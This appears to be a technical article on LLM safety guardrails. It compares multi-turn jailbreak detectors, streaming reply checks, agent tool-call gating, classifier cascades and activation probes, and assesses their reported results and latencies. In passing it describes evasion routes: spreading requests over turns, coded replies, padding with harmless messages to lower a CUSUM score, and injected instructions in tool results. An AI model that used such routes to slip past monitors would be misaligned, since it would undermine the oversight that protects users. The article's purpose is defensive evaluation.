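Suppose a suspicious exchange has raised one number in the record to 0.8, and each later message produces a candidate value of 0. If z is 0.25, the number falls to 0.6 after one turn and to 0.08 after eight. If z is 0.02, the number is still 0.68 after eight turns. The network learns during training when to use a larger or smaller z.

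In the last step, a classifier receives an enlarged version of hₜ together with eₜ and returns the probability of an attack. The direct path from eₜ is meant to preserve the signal of a blatant request, which might otherwise get lost among the numbers carried over from earlier turns. On JailbreakBench, a collection of single prompts, DeepContext caught every harmful request, with a precision of 0.95. Albrethsen and colleagues report no result without the direct path, so its contribution is unknown.

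The record takes little memory. The GRU has three layers, and if each stores 2,048 two-byte numbers, the record for one conversation takes about 12 kilobytes. Records for the roughly 26,000 conversations waiting for their next message in the example service would take about 320 megabytes, compared with nearly 6,000 GiB for the prefix caches of an 8-billion-parameter guard model. The service does have to store the record between turns and recover it after a failure.

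### The DeepContext results

Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn attacks, 35 from each of six sources, and 800 harmless conversations. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. "Turns to detection" is the average number of turns before the first alarm.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Turns to detection | Average time per turn |
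|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 4.24 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 5.83 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 5.03 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 5.73 | 317 ms |
| Google Model Armor | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 4.56 | 81 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 3.12 | 64 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 6.09 | 43 ms |
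| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 5.61 | 235 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 8.00 | 77 ms |

DeepContext has a clear lead in F1, mostly because of its recall. Its precision and recall imply about 28 false alarms among the 800 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 3.5%. At that rate, the example service would raise four or five false alarms a second. Precision would also be far below 0.86 there, because attacks are much rarer than in the test.

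The average number of turns to detection leaves out missed attacks, so a detector that catches only the obvious ones looks fast, as Qwen3Guard does here. The average also does not show whether the alarm came in time. Yan and colleagues measure this by counting the turns between the alarm and the first harmful reply. On three collections, their system raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before that reply, while each of five stateless guardrails raised it too late on average.

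Albrethsen and colleagues say the lead arises because a long transcript dilutes suspicious messages. They compared the F1 scores of four language models given either the full history or only the last five turns.

| Model | Full history | Last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

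None of the models did better with the full history, which fits the explanation. But the differences are small for Granite Guardian and absent for Qwen3Guard, and other studies suggest that the full history can help. Accumulated history reduced both missed attacks and false alarms for Qiu and Li's detector. Mishra and colleagues gave complete eight-turn transcripts to small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, without extra training, and measured AUCs of 0.996 and 0.992.

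These results conflict less than they seem to, because AUC measures how well a model ranks conversations across all possible thresholds, while F1 depends on the one threshold in use. In the Highflame test, Qwen3Guard had high precision and low recall, as one would expect from a model that ranks conversations well but has its threshold set too high. Mishra and colleagues also used attacks built from templates, which were probably easier to recognise. On attacks written by people, Llama Guard's AUC fell to 0.695, though Qwen3Guard's was 0.997. Those conversations had only three user messages each, so they contained little harmless text to dilute the attack.

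### Other explanations for the lead

Highflame sells guardrails, and its employees chose the test, the competitors and their settings. DeepContext's lead over the other detectors may come more from its training than from its recurrent record. Its training data contained 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, including many multi-turn attacks. The other detectors had no comparable training for this test, and some, such as Llama Prompt Guard and Azure Prompt Shield, look mainly for manipulative wording and much less for harmful subjects. A fairer comparison would train the same encoder on the same data without the GRU, but Albrethsen and colleagues do not report one.

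Three of the test sources also supplied training data. These three account for 70 of the 210 attacks and 200 of the 800 harmless conversations in the test. Albrethsen and colleagues excluded the individual test samples from training, but samples from the same source often share a style, especially when a program has generated them. The reported scores cover all sources together, so readers cannot tell whether DeepContext did worse on sources that were not used in training.

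Length may also have helped. The attacks had a median of 7 turns and the harmless conversations 4, and a recurrent network can easily learn to count turns. Mishra and colleagues describe an extreme case, a dataset in which every gradual attack had three user messages and every direct attack had one, so length alone separated the two classes perfectly. To avoid this, they matched the lengths in their own test set.

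Their experiments also show how narrowly a learned record can fit its training data. Their network, also a GRU, had an AUC of 0.993 on the original conversations but 0.829 when they trained and tested it on a version with more varied wording. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 on both versions. When they left one of three attack types out of training and tested on it, the original network still detected gradual pressure on the model perfectly, but its AUC was 0.447 on split-up requests and 0.000 on attacks that collect personal facts. An AUC of zero means that the network rated every attack as safer than every harmless conversation. With four types in training instead of two, the average AUC on the missing type rose from 0.384 to 0.628, which is still poor. Highflame's training set is much larger and more varied, so DeepContext may generalise better, but its test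 was not designed to measure this.

The speed comparison also has problems. The times for the cloud services and GPT-5 nano include the network connection, which is fair to customers who have no other way to use them but reveals little about the classifiers themselves. For Granite Guardian, the paper gives 125 milliseconds in its table and 1,430 milliseconds in its discussion, without explaining the difference. DeepContext averages 19 milliseconds, so it is either about 7 or about 75 times as fast. The paper reports no p99 latency. DeepContext took the same time on an A100 as on the much weaker T4, so fixed overheads probably account for much of that time. On a CPU, a turn took 474 milliseconds.

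A compact record doesn't guarantee a fast check. Mishra and colleagues' network takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing its input signals takes another 73 milliseconds per turn. At 128 turns, that rises to 1,743 milliseconds per turn, because their program recalculates the signals over the whole conversation. In the same measurements, the small Llama Guard processed an entire eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds.

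A more basic limitation is that DeepContext's encoder, as Albrethsen and colleagues describe it, reads only the user's messages. It may therefore miss harm that appears in the model's replies or in a tool's result. Albrethsen and colleagues also mention false alarms on complex function calls, where technical instructions can resemble an attempt to inject code. These false alarms matter for agents, whose traffic consists largely of such calls.

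### Linking messages in a graph

A record can also keep the connections between messages. *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes G-Guard, which stores the conversation as a graph. Each user message is a node, and so is each person, object or concept it mentions. Lines connect a message to the things it mentions and connect related things to each other. When a new message arrives, G-Guard extracts its contents, adds them to the graph and merges any repeated items with their existing nodes.

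A graph neural network, which repeatedly updates each node with information from its neighbours, then classifies the newest message. If a user names a dangerous substance in the first message and asks about related equipment in the sixth, information about the substance can reach the sixth message through the links. A running score would keep nothing of the first message if it had looked harmless.

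G-Guard also uses information from outside the conversation. It combines the messages into one list of numbers, weighting some messages more than others, and searches a database of single questions for the most similar one. It then adds that question to the graph with its label, "harmful" or "benign", and links it to the newest message.

G-Guard correctly classified every test item derived from HarmBench, 96% of those generated with ChatGPT and 76% of those derived from JailbreakBench. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, another open guard model, caught almost none of the attacks. But on HarmBench, every method's accuracy equals its recall, which suggests that this part of the test contained only attacks, in which case a program that flags everything would also have scored 100%.

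The JailbreakBench result is more informative, and most of the benefit there comes from the retrieved question. Without it, accuracy falls from 76% to 53%, while Llama Guard reaches 50% without flagging any attacks. Huang and colleagues used HarmBench, JailbreakBench and GPT-4o as sources both for the questions in their database and for those they expanded into test conversations. They do not say whether they kept the two sets separate. If they didn't, the search could have returned the same question that a test conversation was based on, along with the right answer.

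Huang and colleagues also spread single attacks over more messages. As the attacks grew from 5 to 10 turns, recall fell slightly, while accuracy and precision stayed high. To limit the size of the graph, G-Guard keeps mainly the nodes connected to the highest-weighted messages. In a conversation of more than 500 messages with several attacks, this limit kept the speed roughly constant, whereas the system slowed sharply without it. The paper gives no times in milliseconds, so it is not clear whether G-Guard could run before every reply. The extraction step is a particular concern because it uses GraphRAG, which normally calls a language model.

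### What a record loses and how to explain its decisions

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that trimming the graph can remove important context, especially when an attack is spread over many turns. The other records lose information too. Corll's formula keeps almost nothing of a message that matches no phrase. A GRU can overwrite part of its record with every update, and it is trained to preserve only what mattered in the training attacks. If a user mentions a workplace in the second message and a colleague's daily routine in the thirtieth, the combination may be dangerous, but a record of fixed size may no longer contain the workplace.

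An operator can reduce the loss of detail by keeping a larger record. Yan and colleagues, for example, keep a separate list of numbers for each turn. They use a network that can relate any two turns directly, rather than a recurrent one, because attacks can depend on turns that are far apart. Such a record grows with the conversation unless the service limits it, and it still does not contain the exact words. The surest remedy is to keep the transcript as well and reread it when the record looks suspicious, but this does not help if the record left out the only suspicious detail.

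An early turn can also affect the record for too long. In Corll's formula, the highest score never falls, so a user who wrote one suspicious phrase as part of a game stays closer to the threshold for the rest of the conversation. With CUSUM, by contrast, a few turns with below-average scores bring the total back towards zero, so an attacker can lower it by sending a few harmless messages before continuing.

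The simpler records are much easier to explain. When Corll's proxy blocks a conversation, a reviewer can list the phrases that matched and the points each term added, as in the five-message example. With CUSUM, the reviewer can at least see which turns raised the total. The 2,048 numbers in DeepContext's record have no individual meaning. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest keeping them as a compact audit trail in place of large text logs, but a reviewer could not learn from them what the user had asked or which message caused the alarm. A reviewer deciding a blocked user's complaint would still need the transcript.

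Mishra and colleagues propose attaching a "decision certificate" to every intervention. It lists the signals that contributed most and summarises the relevant parts of the conversation, but omits the thresholds and the exact definitions of the signals so that attackers cannot use them. The main signals can be identified because the network receives eight named inputs per turn, such as the rate of refusals, and standard methods can estimate how much each one contributed. The same methods could identify influential messages or words in DeepContext, but they would not show why its network treated a harmless-looking message as part of an attack.

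## When the check runs, from the user's message to the tool call

A guardrail takes time to check a conversation, whether it rereads the transcript or updates a record, but the user does not always have to wait for the result. The operator can run the check before the main model starts, alongside it, at intervals while the reply streams to the user, or after the reply is complete. A later check has more evidence, but by then the user may have read something harmful, or an agent may have acted.

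### The delay at each point

If the main model waits for the verdict, the first token is delayed by G, the time the check takes. In the example service, the first token normally arrives after 400 ms, so a 100 ms check raises the wait to 500 ms and a 600 ms check raises it to 1 second.

The application can instead send the prompt to the guardrail and the main model at the same moment and hold the reply until the guardrail has answered. The first token then appears when the slower of the two is ready, so the added delay is

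max(0, G − F),

where F is the usual time to first token. The 100 ms check now adds nothing, and the 600 ms check adds 200 ms. Even those 200 ms affect only the start of the reply. The model goes on writing in the meantime and the held text appears all at once, so the reply ends no later than it would have without a check.

When the service can check the full reply depends on the reply's length and the model's speed. Suppose that 300 of the 400 tokens in a turn belong to the reply and that the model writes 50 tokens a second. The reply is then complete after about 6.4 seconds. If the service checks it only then and shows nothing before the verdict, the user waits 6.5 to 7 seconds for the first word.

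Checking the reply in pieces shortens the wait. If each piece has n tokens, the model writes v tokens a second, and each check takes G seconds, the first piece appears (n − 1)/v + G seconds later than the first token would have without a check. At 50 tokens a second, ten-token pieces and a 100 ms check add 280 ms. These pieces arrive every 200 ms, which is too fast for a 600 ms check that handles one piece at a time. That check requires pieces of at least 30 tokens, which raises the added delay to at least 1,180 ms.

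| When the check runs | Added delay, 100 ms check | Added delay, 600 ms check | Reply tokens wasted on a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | 100 ms | 600 ms | none |
| Alongside, reply held until the verdict | 0 | 200 ms | none, or about 10 with the slower check |
| During streaming, each piece held until checked | 280 ms | 1,180 ms | all those written before the alarm |
| After the full reply, reply held | 6.1 s | 6.6 s | 300 |
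| After the full reply, reply already shown | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The waste is small. If the guardrail blocks 1% of messages, the example service blocks ten a second at peak. Running the 600 ms check alongside the model then wastes about 100 of the 300,000 tokens the model writes each second. Checking only complete replies wastes 3,000, or 1%. The model also processes each blocked prompt needlessly, but avoiding this work is rarely a good reason to make every user wait.

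A better reason to finish the check before calling the model is to keep the message from reaching it. If a company uses another firm's model and wants to filter out personal data, a verdict that arrives 100 ms after the data has been sent is too late.

The formula treats F and G as fixed, but both vary between requests. A guardrail with a median of 20 ms and a p99 of 300 ms would usually finish within the 400 ms that the example service needs anyway, so even most slow checks would add no delay if they ran alongside the main model. If the main model produced its first token after 150 ms, the slowest 1% of checks would delay replies by at least 150 ms.

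A check of the user's message also has to anticipate what the model will do with it. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team found that test datasets were less consistent about which prompts are harmful than about which replies are. The team suspects that some datasets label borderline prompts safe because the model may well answer them safely, while others label them harmful. An operator who also checks replies can be more lenient with prompts.

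Checking a reply after the user has seen it can still help stop a multi-turn attack. If the user takes 30 seconds to read the reply and type the next message, a large classifier can reread the entire transcript in that time and stop the conversation before the next turn. This works only if the conversation becomes suspicious at least one turn before the harmful reply. The SafeDream detector raised its alarm only about one turn before that reply on average, which leaves little margin, and in some conversations the alarm must have come later. An attacker who sends messages by script leaves no pause, so the service would have to hold each new turn until it has checked the previous one.

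### Checking a reply while it streams

If the service shows each piece of text while still checking it, any alarm comes after the user has received it. The application can then delete the text from the screen, but the user may have already read or copied it, and a program receiving the reply may have stored it. Streaming guardrails therefore often use a short hold-back buffer, which releases text only after the check.

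In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a buffer of about one sentence. While the guard model checks a sentence together with everything before it, the main model writes the next one. They estimated the delay by replaying test replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with 36 ms per check. Pausing the main model for every check added 576 ms per reply (16 × 36). Letting it continue at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second added only the 36 ms of the final check. At 320 tokens a second, the model finished each piece in about 31 ms, so the checks gradually fell behind and the added delay rose to 102.5 ms.

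These figures describe the delay at the end of the reply. At the beginning, the user also has to wait for the first sentence to finish. In the example service, a ten-token sentence and a 36 ms check would delay the first visible text by 216 ms. The replay also used the average time for every check. On a busy server, one slow check could make the text stop mid-reply.

According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard-Stream adds a small classification layer to a language model and labels each token "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" as it arrives. Even with a prefix cache, the largest version, which has 8 billion parameters, needs about as much computation per token as a chatbot of that size.

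Yu and colleagues measured how soon this version and their own SentGuard reacted. The delay in the table is the average position, counted in sentences, at which the guard first flagged a harmful reply. A harmless reply counts as flagged if the guard raised an alarm at any point in it.

| Test collection | First alarm, Qwen3Guard-Stream | First alarm, SentGuard | Harmless replies flagged, Qwen3Guard-Stream | Harmless replies flagged, SentGuard |
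|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.48 | 1.98 | 10.79% | 7.92% |
| Safe-RLHF | 1.51 | 1.08 | 15.34% | 15.20% |
| XSTest | 2.14 | 1.29 | 3.80% | 4.62% |
| WildGuardTest | 13.18 | 2.58 | 4.00% | 4.49% |
| StreamSafe | 3.76 | 1.68 | 12.59% | 4.8% |

(SentGuard's last figure follows from its reported average of 7.41% over the five collections.)

The count starts at the beginning of the reply, so it includes any harmless opening sentences. On WildGuardTest, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 67% of the harmful replies within six sentences, so a minority of very late alarms probably accounts for much of the average of 13.

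A one-sentence buffer covers the time a check takes, but not the number of sentences a guard needs before it raises an alarm. On StreamSafe, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first alarm at about the fourth sentence, when a one-sentence buffer would have released about three. Holding back four sentences of ten tokens each would give the guard more time, but the user of the example service would wait roughly 0.8 seconds longer for the first text.

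Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two guards to the unit of text each one judges. They argue that single tokens carry too little meaning, which leads to unstable decisions and false alarms. Their results only partly support this, since Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged slightly fewer harmless replies on XSTest and WildGuardTest. Training also had a large effect. SentGuard flagged 61.3% of WildGuardTest's harmful replies within two sentences when trained only on complete replies, and 88.7% when partial replies were added to the training data. They report no false positive rates for this comparison, so the added training may also have made the guard stricter. SentGuard has one of its largest leads on StreamSafe, which is their own dataset and the source of its training data.

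A guardrail that works well on complete replies may be unusable on partial ones. When Yu and colleagues ran such guardrails after every sentence of StreamSafe's replies, the standard Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of the harmless replies at some point and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm, because a single trigger marks the whole reply as unsafe. *NExT-Guard* (2026) scores streaming guards the same way, while *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses a "debounced" rule that ignores isolated triggers. An operator who moves a guardrail from complete replies to streaming has to set its threshold again.

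Even at SentGuard's average of 7.41%, the example service would interrupt 74 replies a second. The rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower, because safety tests contain many harmless texts about sensitive subjects.

Stopping harmful replies early also saves computation. SentGuard needed 5% to 27% of the tokens, depending on the collection, and saved 64 to 451 tokens per harmful reply. The overall saving would be negligible for the example service, because only one in 1,000 conversations contains an attack.

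Two other designs try to stop the text before the harmful part is complete. StreamGuard, the system in *Predict, Don't React*, estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply would be. It can act before any harm appears, but it may stop a reply that would have been harmless. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a method that holds back the piece of text that would complete a forbidden passage. For a narrow policy the operator has written in advance, the method releases exactly what a check with full buffering would release. It cannot detect a paraphrase, so it complements a trained guard rather than replacing one.

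### Judging the reply together with the conversation

A guardrail that checks the prompt and the reply separately can miss an attack that is obvious when the two are read together. The prompt may scatter fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material, or the reply may use a code that makes sense only to someone who knows the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that both techniques got past an earlier guardrail at the company, which used one classifier for prompts and another for replies.

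An attacker who disguises a request in this way gets worse answers from the main model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the main model writes them. A prefix cache limits the computation this takes. The team used its existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, without training it specifically for the new task. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the earlier system, which used a smaller model for replies.

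To compare the systems, Anthropic had testers look for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The team set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat dataset.

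| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.9 |
| Strategies that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Share of production queries refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computation | 100% | 150% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 2.2-fold improvement, though their rates give 2.1. Both figures are very uncertain because one of the rates is based on only two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1 to 32 per million queries. The interval for the separate classifiers is about 10 to 32 per million, almost entirely within the first.

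If the two systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would account for 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, since it received about a quarter of the queries. It would account for two or fewer about one time in four by chance. The real uncertainty is greater because testers refine a promising strategy over many queries, so their attempts are far from independent.

The systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A later cascade of two newer exchange classifiers had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. This is almost the same rate, but the team had changed the questions and the testers' rewards by then.

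The experiment makes an improvement likely, but its size is uncertain. The exchange classifier's design and refusal rate are equally strong reasons in its favor, since it receives evidence that separate classifiers lack and its refusal rate was about half as high on production traffic. When an attack is spread over a conversation, the earlier turns can supply the missing context, as the prompt does here.

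### When one request takes fifty steps

Amazon Web Services (AWS) points out in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) that an agent often takes dozens of steps to complete one request, so a delay that nobody would notice in a chat adds up. If every step waits for a check, 50 steps take 5 seconds longer with a 100 ms check and 30 seconds longer with a 600 ms check. Checking both the tool call and its result doubles these figures.

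A task with many checks is also more likely to run into a rare problem. With 50 independent checks, the chance that at least one takes longer than the p99 latency is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. By the same calculation, a guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps would interrupt about 40% of harmless 50-step tasks.

The service can avoid much of the delay by checking a tool's result while the agent's model plans its next step. As with a user's message, the check adds only the time it runs beyond the planning, so a 600 ms check adds nothing if planning takes two seconds. If the check finds hidden instructions in the result, the service discards the plan before any tool carries it out.

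The next tool call is harder to check in the background. The guardrail needs the finished call, including the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment, and by then the agent is ready to act. Whether the tool can start without a verdict depends on whether the service could still undo or contain the effects afterwards:

- Payments, messages to outsiders, permanent deletions and changes to access rights have to wait.
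- Searches of internal documents, drafts and edits to an isolated copy of a file can usually go ahead.
- Opening a web page may have to wait too if the agent has access to confidential data, because the request itself can carry data out.

Checks that run in the background still have to finish before the agent's next irreversible action. Otherwise, an agent could read a document with hidden instructions to make a payment, and make the payment before the check on the document finished. In a 50-step task, if only 5 steps have to wait and the other checks finish in time, a 100 ms check adds half a second instead of five seconds. The operator must also decide what happens to a waiting action if no verdict arrives.

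### What AWS offers for each step

AWS introduced an interface for such checks, InvokeGuardrailChecks, on 16 June 2026. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, an application can call it before sending a prompt to the model, after the model replies, before a tool runs, after the tool returns a result, or at any other point. For each request, the application selects checks for harmful content, personal data or attacks on the prompt. AWS's *Using the API* divides these attacks into jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (attempts to reveal the operator's instructions), so an agent could check retrieved documents only for injected instructions.

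The interface returns scores between 0 and 1 but takes no action. The application then blocks the step, lets it pass, retries it or sends it to a person for review. It can use a strict threshold for payments and a lenient one for searches. The protection therefore depends on the application's code, which must request the check at the right moment and wait for the result.

A gateway between the agent and its tools can enforce the check instead. On 17 June, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) that its gateway could apply guardrails to tool inputs and outputs in real time. The gateway enforces them outside the agent's code, so a manipulated agent cannot skip them on calls that pass through it.

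AWS has since let other vendors supply the detection. IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the security company Check Point returns its findings and the gateway allows or denies the action. The announcement doesn't cover the delay this adds. AWS also previewed Greenlight, which translates a company's written rules into formal ones and checks each of an agent's actions against them from a separate environment, according to Infobae's *Amazon amplía su alianza con OpenAI y anuncia nuevas herramientas de seguridad* (2026).

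A tool call can be harmless on its own but dangerous given what came before it. AWS announced a preview of stateful checks on 29 November 2026, according to a secondhand summary on the news site AiSeek, *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). The application sends the service the earlier turns and its own instructions to the model, and the service selects the parts relevant to the current turn.

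The preview has two checks. One looks for attacks on the prompt, including attacks that are spread over several turns or come from a tool's result. It should also produce fewer false alarms, such as flagging an instruction to a coding agent to ignore generated files, which resembles an attack when read out of context. The other examines prompts and tool calls for security threats, such as connections to known malicious addresses, commands that could expose passwords, and calls that break a security principle given the session so far. If this second check flags a call before the tool runs, the application can stop the call, ask the user to confirm it, or only log it.

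AiSeek notes that the announcement contains no performance figures, so the benefit of the added context is unknown. Automatic selection can also leave out a relevant turn. Access is limited to approved customers in two US regions. Asking the user to confirm a call takes far longer than running any classifier, and users asked to confirm too many harmless calls may stop reading the requests.

### Reviewing the whole session afterwards

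Some systems judge each action immediately and the whole session later. Bedrock Data, a company unrelated to Amazon's Bedrock service, sells a tool to prevent agents from leaking data. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* (2026) relays the company's claims that the tool compares each action with the user's apparent purpose and the actions before it, then reviews the complete session for permitted actions that together expose data. The company promises "minimal latency" but gives no number.

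Snowflake, a business data platform company, has described a similar review for its own agents, called Dangerous Agent Activity Detection (DAAD). A small model screens every trajectory, the sequence of steps an agent takes, and a larger reasoning model examines only those that look suspicious. The larger model also receives information such as the user's role and permissions. For each trajectory, the system returns a decision with supporting evidence, a short explanation and a confidence score.

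Snowflake tried the system for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions by employees whose job is to test the company's systems by attacking them. The system initially found risky activity by every one of these employees, but it issued no alerts after taking their permissions into account. This context can therefore suppress false alarms about authorised work, but the trial didn't measure how many real attacks the system would catch, because there were no alerts to count. An intruder using one of these employees' accounts might also avoid alerts for the same reason.

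The system now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day within the company and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36, which is few enough for people to review. At the peak of the example service, the same rate would produce up to one flag every four seconds.

In another trial, Snowflake analysed about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineering staff, and DAAD flagged three users. Two were false positives, caused by software development that resembled a network scan. The third flag was correct, as an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace, but DAAD reviewed the trajectory only after it had finished, too late to prevent this. Snowflake does not state how many users took part, so the false positive rate per user is unknown. Three other models also reviewed every trajectory, with people settling any disagreements, but Snowflake does not report how many dangerous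 trajectories this review found that DAAD had missed. It also gives no response times.

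## Cheap checks first, expensive checks only on suspicion

Snowflake's two-model review is a cascade, a sequence of classifiers in which a lightweight one screens everything and a more compute-intensive one examines only what the first finds suspicious. The second classifier can be large enough to interpret a whole conversation because it seldom runs, but it cannot stop attacks that the first one misses.

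### The cost and recall of two stages

Let c₁ be the cost of running the first classifier on a turn, c₂ the cost of running the second, and p the share of turns that the first one escalates, or passes on to the second. The average cost per turn is

C = c₁ + p·c₂.

Cunningham and colleagues built such a cascade at Anthropic. Its first stage used about a third as much compute as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute, C is 0.333 + 0.1, or 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total (0.333 ÷ 0.433), which matches the share they report. Running the second stage on everything would take 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade. Halving the first stage's compute would reduce the total by 38%, compared with 12% for halving the share escalated.

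To catch an attack, both stages have to respond to it. The recall of the cascade is

R = r₁·r₂,

where r₁ is the share of attacks that the first stage escalates and r₂ is the share of those escalated attacks that the second stage flags. With values of 95% and 90%, R is 85.5%. Improving the second stage can never raise R above r₁.

The operator has to measure the second stage's recall, r₂, on the attacks that the first stage flags. Suppose the second stage would catch 90 of 100 attacks on its own, and the first stage misses 5. If the second stage would also have missed those 5, the cascade still catches 90. If it would have caught all 5, the cascade catches only 85.

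The false positive rates of the two stages multiply. If the first stage escalates 10% of harmless turns and the second wrongly flags 1% of those, users see refusals on 0.1% of harmless turns. The first stage can therefore use a much lower threshold for flagging turns than a classifier that blocks messages by itself.

In a long conversation, the second stage can use more compute than the formula predicts. With a prefix cache, a classifier that checks every turn of the example service processes 3,200 tokens per conversation. A second stage that runs on one turn in ten has usually cached nothing and must read the transcript from the start. If escalations fall evenly over the conversation, it processes 10% of 14,400 tokens, or 1,440, which is 45% of the cached classifier's work rather than 10%. If the first stage uses a third of the cached classifier's compute, the whole cascade would save only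 about a fifth. The real saving is probably larger, because suspicious turns tend to occur in the same conversations, where the second stage can reuse its cache. The second stage also needs far less memory if it stores caches only for conversations it has examined.

The first stage can also block some messages by itself. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* describes GuardChain, a three-stage cascade that works on text alone. A pattern filter first looks for known attack phrases, which takes less than a millisecond. A small classifier running on a CPU then gives the message a score s. It blocks the message if s is above 0.5 + δ, allows it if s is below 0.5 − δ, and escalates anything in between to a larger model on a GPU. A smaller δ saves GPU time but misses more attacks.

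If the earlier stages can also block messages outright, recall becomes b + e·r₂, where b is the share of attacks they block and e is the share they escalate. Harmless messages they block are not checked again. The design works best if the classifiers make different mistakes. In one comparison of a simple statistical classifier with a neural network, only 23% of the errors overlapped.

The first stage can check for a subject instead of an attack. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier in OpenAI's biology safeguards only checks whether the content is about biology. This could help against gradual escalation, because an attacker who splits a request into small steps can probably hide its purpose more easily than its subject. But it also sends biology students' ordinary conversations about their subject to the next stage.

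### Anthropic's first cascade

Cunningham and colleagues used their cascade to protect Claude Opus 4. The second stage was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, with its threshold set so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat if run alone. They set the first stage's threshold to escalate "the vast majority" of attacks in Anthropic's internal collections, but they do not give the exact share, so r₁ is unknown.

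Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the single exchange classifier, but they needed less time to find one, 33 hours on average. No strategy from the bounty programme extracted sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most questions in a field, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results therefore do not show that the cascade could withstand a more determined attacker.

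The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of this saving came from other changes. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a 3-fold reduction to the updated second-stage classifier alone, and they also mention improvements to the software that runs the classifiers. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade itself, compared with 2.3 from the formula. They don't explain the difference, which may be partly due to rounding. An operator who adds a similar first stage to an existing classifier can expect to cut compute by about half.

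### How a probe works

The first stage used most of the compute. To cut that to almost nothing, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the stage with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations instead of the text.

As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context. The model has to compute them anyway to write its reply. The probe joins the lists from all layers into one long list, ψₜ, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

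zₜ = W·ψₜ + b.

The score zₜ is in log-odds, so 0 means a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe of this kind needs about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Single-token scores fluctuate, so during training the probe averages the latest 16. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. Alone, the 8 would correspond to a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −1.4, which corresponds to 20%. If all 16 tokens score 1, the probability is 73%. A steady signal therefore raises the probability more than an isolated spike does. In live use, the service replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which gives the newest tokens the most weight and requires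 storing only one number.

Such a probe is hard to train because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and an ordinary training method would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can also start with the same sentences, so the method would push the score for this shared beginning towards 50%.

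Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the penalties. If z̄ₜ is the averaged score at token t, its penalty gets the weight

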